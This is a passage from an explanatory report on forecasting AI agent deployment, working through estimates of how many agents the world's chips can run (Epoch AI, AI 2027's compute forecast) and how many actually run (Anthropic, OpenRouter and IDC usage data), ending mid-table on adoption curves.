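agents that can run at once = chips used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

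The result is an upper limit rather than a forecast of use. If a company's chips can write 1 million tokens a second and each agent writes 50, the company can run 20,000 agents. If its customers have work for only 3,000, only 3,000 will run. The limit also depends on the AI model behind the agents. Switching to a model that needs half as much computing per token would raise the limit to 40,000 without new chips.

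### From OpenAI's chips to digital workers

The best-known calculation of this kind is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. Epoch AI first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day.

One estimate started from hardware. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, and used 44% of it for inference. The inference share could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, assuming the chips ran at 5% to 30% of their rated speed. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

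The other started from use. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two figures gave a median of 19 trillion. But the second measures what people used, not what the chips could have produced, so the combined figure is not purely an upper limit.

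Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens equal a person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. A second estimate uses software tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which would be 800,000 to 8 million over a full day.

| Basis | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
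|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The published median is 7 million, and the 90% range runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the software range, so the thinking-speed method seems to have affected mainly the top of the 90% range.

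Most of the width of that range comes from converting tokens into workers. The figures for tokens per working day differ by a factor of 33, while those for tokens produced per day differ by a factor of 10. If the two errors are independent, the conversion accounts for about 70% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty about the number of chips adds much less, because Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total was only 0.8 million to 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

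Even these figures don't account for the whole range. The lowest result they allow is 1.25 million workers (10 trillion tokens divided by 8 million), which is three times the published lower limit, so Epoch AI's simulation must have included more extreme values than its article lists.

A more accurate count of chips would therefore barely narrow the estimate. Measuring how many tokens agents use on ordinary office work would help much more, although the number would vary by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed method would assign to a human translator.

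### Comparing chips with brains

Some earlier estimates skipped tokens and divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could match about 116,000 brains:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and mistakenly describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, which is only 60 to 70 times as large.

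The real gap is smaller still, because this calculation assumes each brain works 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's digital workers work eight. With eight-hour days, the chips could match about 350,000 brains, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

The brain method assumes that a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the brain's own speed is hard to estimate. The METR tests measured how many tokens a model used to finish tasks that take people a known time. This makes them a better basis for estimating the number of agents, although they cover only software work.

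### How fast a rack of chips can work

In May 2026, Epoch AI made a more detailed estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could produce, assuming they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It counted the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. These chips work together in racks of 72.

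A rack handles a request in two stages. First it reads all the input at once and stores a set of numbers for each token in the KV cache. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, fetching the whole cache from memory for each new token. The first stage is limited mostly by how fast the chips calculate, and the second mostly by how fast they can move data from memory.

Operators can overlap the two, so the total time is roughly the longer of the calculation time and the memory time. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a GB200 rack serving N users at once needs about:

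calculation time = 1.5 × N milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × N milliseconds

The rack spends nearly all of the 869 milliseconds fetching the model. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack must fetch all of it for each of the 1,000 output tokens. But one fetch serves every user, so the rack is far more efficient with many users. With 100 users, it needs 919 milliseconds to write 100,000 tokens, or about 109,000 a second. With 869 users, it needs about 1,300 milliseconds and writes 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, calculation speed is the limit, and adding users slows everyone down without raising total output.

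Real racks don't reach these speeds, so Epoch AI calibrated the model on 111 test runs from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as a reproducible benchmark that doesn't favor any chipmaker. The best fit had chips calculating at 65% of their rated speed and moving data at 30%, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut a GB200 rack's output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. (The higher figure also allows for a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check.)

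This calibration, which resembles electric utilities' statistically adjusted models, is an advantage over the 2025 estimate, but the tests don't cover the conditions that matter most. The largest tests used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation. The uncorrected model overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though the error was smaller for faster systems.

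Scaled up to all 3.4 million chips, the model gives these totals:

| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | World output, tokens a second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| Long agent task | 128,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

### Why long agent tasks cost so much

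The world's chips can generate one-fortieth as many tokens per second on long agent tasks as on short requests, mostly because long tasks require them to process more input for each token they generate. A chip processes 129,000 tokens to generate 1,000 in a long task, about 14 times the 9,000 it processes in a short request.

Each token in a long task also takes about 2.8 times as much chip time to process. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so 16 times as much input requires roughly 256 times as many comparisons. The KV cache also grows, from 280 megabytes to about 4.5 gigabytes per user. A chip can fetch the model from memory once for many users, but it has to fetch a separate cache for each one.

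An agent's input gets longer with each step. When a coding agent opens a file, runs a test and reads the error message, all of that becomes part of the input for its next step. Much of each input therefore repeats the previous one, and Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, describes agents as mostly rereading what they have already seen.

Epoch AI's model leaves out caching and assumes that the chips read every request from the beginning. If an agent's next step has 128,000 tokens of input and the rack still holds the cache for 95% of them, the rack needs to read only 6,400 new tokens. But it must still fetch the full 4.5-gigabyte cache for every token it writes, and store that cache between steps. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations strain the chips' fastest memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory. The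 true capacity for long agent tasks is probably well above 0.5 billion tokens a second, but the gain depends on how much memory is available.

Two other simplifications partly cancel each other out. The model includes only 40% of the world's AI computing power but allocates all of it to inference. If companies used 44% of all chips for inference, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, and those chips were as efficient as the ones in the model, capacity would be about 10% higher. Older chips are less efficient, so actual capacity may be lower than the model's estimate.

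The choice of model makes more difference. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price covered the cost of running the model and that Moonshot sold close to cost. On those guesses, GPT-5.5 costs 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and the world's chips could generate only about 130 million tokens a second with it on long tasks. People who want the best agents will also use models much more capable than Kimi K2.6, which scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

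### Five growth rates for one industry

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the world's AI chips. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3× | Average since 2022 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Total computing power in 8-bit calculations | 2.6× | Latest year |
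| Tokens a second from a fixed model | 3.4× | Projection from May 2026 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6× | Latest year |

The average growth of 3.3 times a year in Epoch AI's data on chip production includes a surge in 2023. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that sales have since grown more slowly, at 2.5 times a year. When sales grow at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate, so the total's growth of 2.6 times in the latest year is about as expected.

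The projection of 3.4 comes from the May model, in which Epoch AI expected chips' combined calculating speed to grow 3.4-fold a year and their combined memory speed 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits the number of tokens. Epoch AI reported a lower figure of 2.6 in November, perhaps because the 3.4 reflects earlier years, when growth was faster.

The figure of 4.6 is for agents specifically and comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). It relies on an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in calculating speed. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6).

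The number of agents that chips can run may not keep growing faster than their computing power. Suppose a company has 100 old chips that run one agent each. It adds 100 new chips, each with 2.5 times the computing power and able to run six agents. Its total computing power rises from 100 to 350 units, or 3.5-fold, while its capacity for agents rises from 100 to 700, or sevenfold. The next year it adds 140 more of the new chips. Computing power doubles to 700 units, and agent capacity grows 2.2-fold to 1,540. Once most of the chips are new, the two measures grow at nearly the same rate until manufacturers make another large improvement.

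The number of agents that can run on a megawatt of power can differ greatly between chip generations. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, has a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. On that benchmark, NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the previous-generation H200. The result is for one model and one speed requirement, and NVIDIA had an incentive to choose a favorable case. But even a much smaller gain would mean that forecasters can't convert a forecast of data-center power into a number of agents at a fixed rate.

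The choice of growth rate soon matters more than the starting level. Over four years, capacity grows 46-fold at 2.6 times a year, 134-fold at 3.4 and 448-fold at 4.6. For the next year or so, 4.6 is the most relevant rate for agents, because companies are still installing the newer chips. After that, 3.4 is a safer assumption, though it still requires memory and calculating speed to grow faster than chip sales have recently.

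### Counting agents directly

Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (October 2026) estimates the number of agents without counting tokens. It projects 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. It then calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make with that memory and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

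They found that, with today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week, so this range corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

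The May model gives a similar result for the more capable AI models. It assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 0.5 billion tokens a second would support 14 million agents on long tasks at the end of 2025. Growth of 3.4 times a year would bring that to 165 million after two years, near the top of the implied range. Both estimates come from Epoch AI and neither has been checked against a measured outcome, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent.

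Li and Bye count the hours agents work, whereas the 2025 estimate tried to measure the work done, so their agents are not equivalent to that estimate's digital workers. They would count five minutes for an agent that finished an hour's work in that time, and a full hour for one that spent an hour on a useless answer. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

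Li and Bye's comparison with revenue shows how far a ceiling can be from a forecast. If only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Falling prices could close much of that gap, since customers would get more work for the same money. Companies might also use the chips for research, and Li and Bye say demand may not grow fast enough to prevent a glut.

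### Copies and speed in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many AI researchers the leading company could run. The calculation has four steps:

1. The world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.
2. The leading company uses 15% to 20% of them, or about 15 million on average in the last quarter of 2027.
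3. It devotes 6% of its share to running AI researchers, which comes to about 1 million H100-equivalents.
4. It does this on 10,000 specialized chips, each with the calculating speed of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200.

The company can then choose between more copies of its AI and faster ones. Dean works through an example with 1,000 of these chips and a model of 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model takes up 5 and other uses need 1.8, which leaves 11 for KV caches. A copy with a 20,000-token context, meaning the text it is working with, needs 25 gigabytes:

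11,000 ÷ 25 = 440 copies per chip

The 1,000 chips can therefore run 440,000 copies. To write one token for each copy, the chips must read the model and all the caches, which total 16 terabytes. They read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

The company could make each copy faster by spreading each model over ten chips and running only ten copies on it. It would then have 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second, which is 30 times as fast. Total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, so a count of copies means little unless their speed is also given.

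Dean expects the company to choose something in between. For the last quarter of 2027, the main table lists 600,000 copies of a smaller model, each writing 430 tokens a second. The summary gives about 1 million copies at 500 words a second, roughly 2.6 times the total output, and Dean does not explain the difference.

The table's figures come to about 22 trillion tokens a day. That equals 93 million digital workers by Epoch AI's thinking-speed measure, or 2.8 million to 28 million by its software-task measure. So the same forecast can mean 600,000 agents or 93 million workers.

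### Checking the inputs

The scenario's dates for 2027 haven't arrived, but some of the inputs can be compared with later estimates.

| Input | Forecast in April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 18 million | About 21 million |
| Yearly growth in the world stock | 2.25× | 2.6× in the latest year |
| Leading company's chips in 2025, H100-equivalents | 1 million on average | 1.1 million for OpenAI in late 2025 |
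| Leading company's spending on computing in 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | About $36 billion for Anthropic |
| Average context | 20,000 tokens | About 25,000 for coding agents |

The figure of 21 million H100-equivalents starts from Epoch AI's count of 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips. Dean rates each at 2.5 H100s, which gives 8.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 40% of the world total by Epoch AI's estimate. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 55 million by the end of the year. Dean's forecast of 40 million would then be 27% too low, a gap of only about four months' growth at that rate.

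Spending was also close to the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that growth rate, it would spend about $36 billion in 2026. Dean gives $30 billion for the leading company in one table and $40 billion in another.

This is a good record for a forecast made 20 months ago about a market growing this fast. But it covers chips and spending, which companies commit to well in advance. Nobody has tested the forecast of the number of copies, which depends on assumptions about how companies will use the chips.

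Context length is one of them. A 25,000-token average is close to Dean's figure, but long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens. At 128,000 tokens per copy, each chip in the example could hold 68 copies instead of 440. But model designers have also shrunk the cache. Dean assumed 1.25 megabytes per token, while Kimi K2.6 needs about 0.035. Much of the difference comes from the size of the hypothetical model, but a more compact design would still let each chip hold many more copies.

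The 6% share is the most uncertain input, and Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. The company could run more AI researchers, but in the scenario it needs most of its other chips for their experiments and for training. The number of copies is proportional to the share, so 12% would allow twice as many. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If that continued for long, Dean's forecast that the share would rise only from 4% in 2026 to 6% in 2027 would be much too low.

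## Estimating agent use from users, tasks and tokens

The supply of chips limits how many agents can run, but the number that actually run depends on how much work people give them. The bottom-up equation for agents multiplies users, tasks per user and tokens per task, and the number of users is itself a product:

users = people with access × share who use agents

The share of tasks that people leave to run unattended also matters, because it limits how many tasks one person can hand over. Companies published much more data on these quantities in 2026, but most of it covers only their own customers, and some measures something slightly different from what a forecaster needs.

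### Accounts and agents at work

Access to agents can change overnight. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work across a user's apps, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. On December 2 it extended them to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so an office worker can have an agent without asking for one.

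*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the wider release as competition with Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026).

The number of accounts gives little idea of how many agents are running at once. Suppose 30% of those 10 million people use their agent in a given week, and each gives it three ten-minute tasks. The agents then work a total of 1.5 million hours over the 168 hours in the week, so about 9,000 are running at a typical moment, fewer than one per thousand accounts. Agents that watch prices or an inbox all day, a use for which OpenAI advertises Dots, would run for longer.

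The number of people with access also depends on tokens per task. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to Dots at first partly because they need so much computing power, and that the company credits more efficient models for the wider release. A forecaster who lowers tokens per task but keeps the number of users fixed would miss this effect.

Some surveys of businesses measure the share of firms that use agents. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) reports that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had put agents into production. A bank with one agent that resets passwords counts as much in this survey as a bank with ten thousand agents. Other surveys ask about investment, which is a looser test of adoption than use. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presents an IDC survey of 992 enterprises in which 60% were investing in agents for IT, 41% for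 operations and 13% for legal work.

Traffic data come closer to measuring work. OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) sorts traffic by API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. Each month OpenRouter scores every key from 0 to 1 on seven signals, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. It labels a key agentic at 0.5 or above and human below 0.25. The labels reflect how a key is used, so a person may be closely supervising an "agentic" one.

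In October 2026, agentic keys generated 76% of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Their average request had 86,200 tokens, and their average conversation had 112 turns. If each turn is one request:

790 trillion × 0.76 ÷ 86,200 ≈ 7 billion requests

7 billion ÷ 112 ≈ 62 million conversations

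That is about 2 million conversations a day. This is only a rough count of tasks, since users can do several tasks in one conversation or spread a task over several.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It handled roughly 1% of the world's inference when it was processing 28 trillion tokens a week, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. Its customers favor cheap models, and open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens in late November. People who use an AI company's own coding agent through a subscription generally don't appear in its data.

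Even within OpenRouter, agents' share of use depends on how use is measured. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

### How much work people hand over

The best data on use per person come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions. Each instruction leads to 2,400 words of output and about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A session therefore has roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words of output.

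Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A forecaster can't easily convert those hours into tasks, because they can include time when the person is reading or typing. The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Use per person also depends on the user's expertise. An instruction from a novice at the task typically leads to five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert leads to 12 actions and 3,200 words. If novices join faster than existing users gain experience, average use per person can fall while total use grows. A forecaster who applied the early users' average to everyone would then overestimate the total.

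The June study leaves out agents that run without a person in the session, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This omission matters for forecasts because a person's time limits supervised use much more than unsupervised use. Suppose an engineer has 480 minutes a day to review agents' work and each review takes 5 minutes:

tasks per day = 480 ÷ (5 × share of tasks reviewed)

An engineer who reviews every task can hand over 96 a day. Reviewing half raises the limit to 192, and reviewing 10% raises it to 960. Cutting the share reviewed from 100% to 95% adds only five tasks a day, but cutting it from 10% to 5% adds 960. Tasks per user could therefore grow slowly for years and then very quickly, even if the share reviewed falls at a steady pace.

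In early 2026 people were still closely involved in agents' work. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made by customers' software and found that a human appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest work and 67% for the most complex. These figures are uncertain because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's system. They also describe single tool calls, so a long job with hundreds of calls counts for more than a short one.

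People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them are probably still watching the agent, so the rate of automatic approval overstates how much work it does without supervision.

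The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median barely changed throughout. A forecast extrapolated from the longest turns would describe a tiny group of users.

Anthropic concludes that people give agents less independence than the models can handle. It cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how long the tasks take a person, so it isn't directly comparable with how long an agent runs. Models have improved a great deal since then, and METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours. The unused ability means that agent use could rise quickly even without better models, but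 it doesn't show how soon people will change their habits.

### Why tokens per task is unstable

Some energy forecasts multiply the energy of one query by growth in users, which assumes that the size of a request stays constant. Mytton criticizes this method in *AI data center energy in 2026*. An agent can turn one request into many model calls, with searches and checks in between, so the number of prompts no longer shows how much work the model does.

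The size of each request has also changed. Epoch AI based its figures for typical requests partly on *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, where the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The average agentic request in October 2026 was more than three times the size of the 25,000-token coding request in Epoch AI's model and more than four times the 20,000-token context assumed in the compute forecast for *AI 2027*.

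Most of these tokens are history that the agent rereads. If it starts with S tokens of instructions and files and adds d tokens at each step, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

total = n × S + d × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

With S = 10,000 and d = 1,000, a 20-step task takes 390,000 tokens and a 40-step task takes 1.18 million, so doubling the steps roughly triples the tokens. In the 20-step task, only 29,000 tokens are new, and the model has already read the other 93%.

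Measured traffic has a similar pattern. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that cached (stored) input rose from about 60% of agents' tokens in January to just under 90% in September, when output made up about 1%. Much of that increase probably came from companies getting better at storing context, since the median provider's cache rate for agents rose from 44% to 85%.

Cached tokens cost much less than new ones. At Claude Sonnet 5's prices, a million typical agent tokens cost $0.51 with caching and $2.08 without it. A forecaster who multiplies all tokens by the normal input price would overestimate spending about fourfold.

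Longer tasks and extra agents can make token use grow much faster than the number of tasks. Suppose a company gives its agents 100 tasks a day, each taking 20 steps with the same S and d as above. A year later it gives them 200 tasks a day, each taking 40 steps, and a second agent takes 30 steps to check each result. The table includes only input tokens.

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
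| Tasks per day | 100 | 200 | 2× |
| Steps per task, both agents | 20 | 70 | 3.5× |
| Tokens per task | 390,000 | 1,915,000 | 4.9× |
| Tokens per day | 39 million | 383 million | 9.8× |
| New tokens per day, excluding repeats | 2.9 million | 17.6 million | 6.1× |

Token use rises almost tenfold while the number of tasks only doubles. If a better model then lets both agents finish in half as many steps, the company will use 129 million tokens a day for the same 200 tasks, only 3.3 times the first year's total. The same growth in tasks can therefore produce very different growth in tokens, depending on the model. For the same reason, a forecaster can't reliably infer the number of tasks from token growth alone.

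### The estimate for software engineers

Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers, described earlier, shows how much one factor can matter. The number of engineers who use AI daily comes from a world total and a mid-2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow:

30 million × 0.47 = 14.1 million engineers

Epoch AI estimated use per person from reports about two companies. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token, which gives roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. At Apple, some engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. After paying for input tokens, that would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6.

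14.1 million × 1 million ÷ 86,400 seconds = 163 million tokens a second

14.1 million × 25 million ÷ 86,400 seconds = 4.1 billion tokens a second

Epoch AI rounds these to 200 million and 4 billion. Estimates of the number of engineers range from 20 million to 50 million, a factor of 2.5, while use per person varies by a factor of 25. If the two ranges are equally reliable and their errors are independent, use per person accounts for more than 90% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, so a better count of engineers would hardly narrow the estimate.

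Basing use per person on Meta and Apple probably also makes the estimate too high. Both are rich technology companies, and $300 a day is a spending limit, not an average. If all 14.1 million engineers spent that much on 250 days a year, the total would be about $1.1 trillion. The leading AI companies would reach about that much annual revenue by the end of 2027 only if their revenue kept growing fivefold each year.

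Meta's average is more useful, but an estimate based on it has errors in both directions. The average includes employees who don't write software, so Meta's engineers probably use more. But the assumed share of output tokens looks too high. Output is about 1% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, whereas the assumed 25 to 1 ratio of input to output implies nearly 4%. At 1%, each Meta employee would generate about 240,000 output tokens a day, and the low end of the estimate would fall to about 40 million tokens a second.

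A typical Claude Code session contains 9,600 words, or roughly 13,000 tokens, so an engineer would need about 75 such sessions to reach 1 million tokens in a day. Hidden reasoning and unsupervised agents could make up much of the difference, but an ordinary engineer with one interactive agent would fall far short.

Estimates of the world total provide a stronger check. Epoch AI cites the newsletter Exponential View's figure of about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers. At Meta's rate, 14.1 million engineers would use 3.8 billion tokens a second, counting input and output. Google alone was processing 1.2 billion, much of it probably for search summaries. Together they would account for the entire world total, leaving nothing for chatbots or any other use. The high end cannot describe current use, because 4.1 billion output tokens a second, with 25 input tokens for each output token,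 would mean a total of 106 billion tokens a second, 21 times the world total.

Epoch AI calculated what engineers would demand if they all used AI as intensely as people at Meta or Apple, so its result is a scenario of possible demand. To estimate actual use, a forecaster would need data from ordinary companies. Suppose a tenth of the 14.1 million engineers use as much as Meta's average employee and the rest use a tenth as much. Average use is then 190,000 output tokens a day per engineer, and the total is about 31 million a second, less than a fifth of the low end of Epoch AI's range.

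Engineers are also only part of the market. Software made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. An estimate for all agents needs many more categories, and most of them have much less data.

### Forecasts of a billion agents

IDC forecasts the number of agents directly. In December 2025 it predicted more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. Its model adds up four types of agent: those inside other applications, standalone products, agents that companies configure without programming, and agents built for one company. The forecast also includes 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion tokens a day.

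IDC had earlier forecast more than 1.3 billion agents by 2028, according to Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025). A 40-fold rise over four years is about 2.5-fold a year, so 1 billion agents in 2029 implies roughly 400 million in 2028, less than a third of the earlier figure. IDC may have lowered its forecast or changed what it counts, since the newer forecast covers only "actively deployed" agents.

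IDC's article lists the types of agent but gives no rule for counting agents. A lead agent with four helpers could count as one agent or five. Even a correct count would be a poor guide to how much agents are used, as with the forecast of 50 billion connected devices.

Without a shared rule for counting agents, only IDC can check its forecast of their number, and it would have to use its own later count. Data-center forecasters had the same problem when they checked one equipment count against another.

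The token forecast is easier to test, and it has already failed. In the last full week of November 2026, OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens, or about 36 trillion a day. If the agentic share that week matched the share for November, agents used about 28 trillion of those daily tokens. OpenRouter, a small service, was therefore handling more than seven times the agent traffic that IDC forecast for the whole world in 2029.

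Dividing IDC's totals would have shown the problem in 2025. They imply 217 actions per agent per day, which is plausible, but only 17 tokens per action, or about a dozen words. IDC's article gives the unit for its total of 3.7 trillion as "TeraTokens/Calls", so the total may mix tokens with calls to other software. However, Perilli's slides for IDC label the same number as tokens per day.

IDC's cost forecast looks more reasonable than its token forecast, but only because its tokens per action are too low and its implied price per token is too high, and these errors partly cancel. IDC expected the tokens to cost more than $68 billion a year, or about $50 per million. Tokens used through OpenRouter's agentic keys cost $0.12 per million in early November 2026. IDC's forecast works out to about 0.09 cents per action, compared with about 1 cent for an average agentic request on OpenRouter. These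 costs differ by a factor of about 12, while tokens per action differ by a factor of 5,000.

The forecast of 217 actions per agent per day also implies that a billion agents might be doing little work. On OpenRouter, the median gap between an agentic key's requests is 8.5 seconds. If each action takes that long, an agent works for about 31 minutes a day, and on average only 21 million of the billion are running at once.

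## Trend and top-down forecasts of agent deployment

IDC's token forecast failed because it implied far too few tokens per action. Other forecasters don't count agents, so they don't need figures such as tokens per action. They extend a trend in tokens or revenue, fit a curve to the number of users, project what agents will be able to do, or start from the size of the labor force and work down. These methods need fewer inputs than a usage model, but each depends on an assumption that the available data can't confirm.

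### Extending the growth of tokens and revenue

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processed had been growing about tenfold a year, as had the total for all providers. A later figure from Google suggests slower growth. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, traffic would grow about 3.8-fold in a year (1.4⁴). Over two years it would grow about 15-fold, compared with 100-fold if it grew tenfold a year.

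The two rates measure different things. The tenfold figure covers all of Google's services, including search summaries, and API traffic in one quarter could be unusual. Salesforce's tokens grew 152% in one quarter earlier in the year, a rate that would produce a 40-fold rise if it lasted a year.

Agents' tokens can also grow faster than total tokens while their share of the total rises. Suppose total tokens grow tenfold in a year and agents' share rises from 40% to 80%. Agents' tokens then grow 20-fold. The next year, their share can rise only to 100%, so their tokens can grow at most 12.5-fold if the total grows tenfold again. Extrapolating the 20-fold growth would therefore produce too high a forecast.

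Revenue is less sensitive to how often agents reread the same text, because cached tokens are cheap. But its growth rate also depends on which companies are measured. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That total includes ordinary computing and storage. Salesforce's revenue from its agent product roughly tripled in a year, and Li and Bye put the growth of the leading AI companies at fivefold. Revenue can also understate growth in use when prices fall. If revenue doubles while the price of a token halves, customers are using four times as many tokens.

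### Fitting an adoption curve

The number of users can't grow forever, and an adoption curve builds in a limit. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known version in 1969:

new users in a year = (p + q × N ÷ m) × (m − N)

N is the number of users so far, and m is the number who will ever adopt the product. The coefficient p is the chance that a person adopts in a given year without influence from others, and q is the strength of imitation. Growth speeds up as more people see others using the product, then slows as fewer non-users remain.

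The difficulty is that m has little effect on the early years. The table shows two markets that start from zero, but one ends up ten times as large as the other.

| Users, millions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
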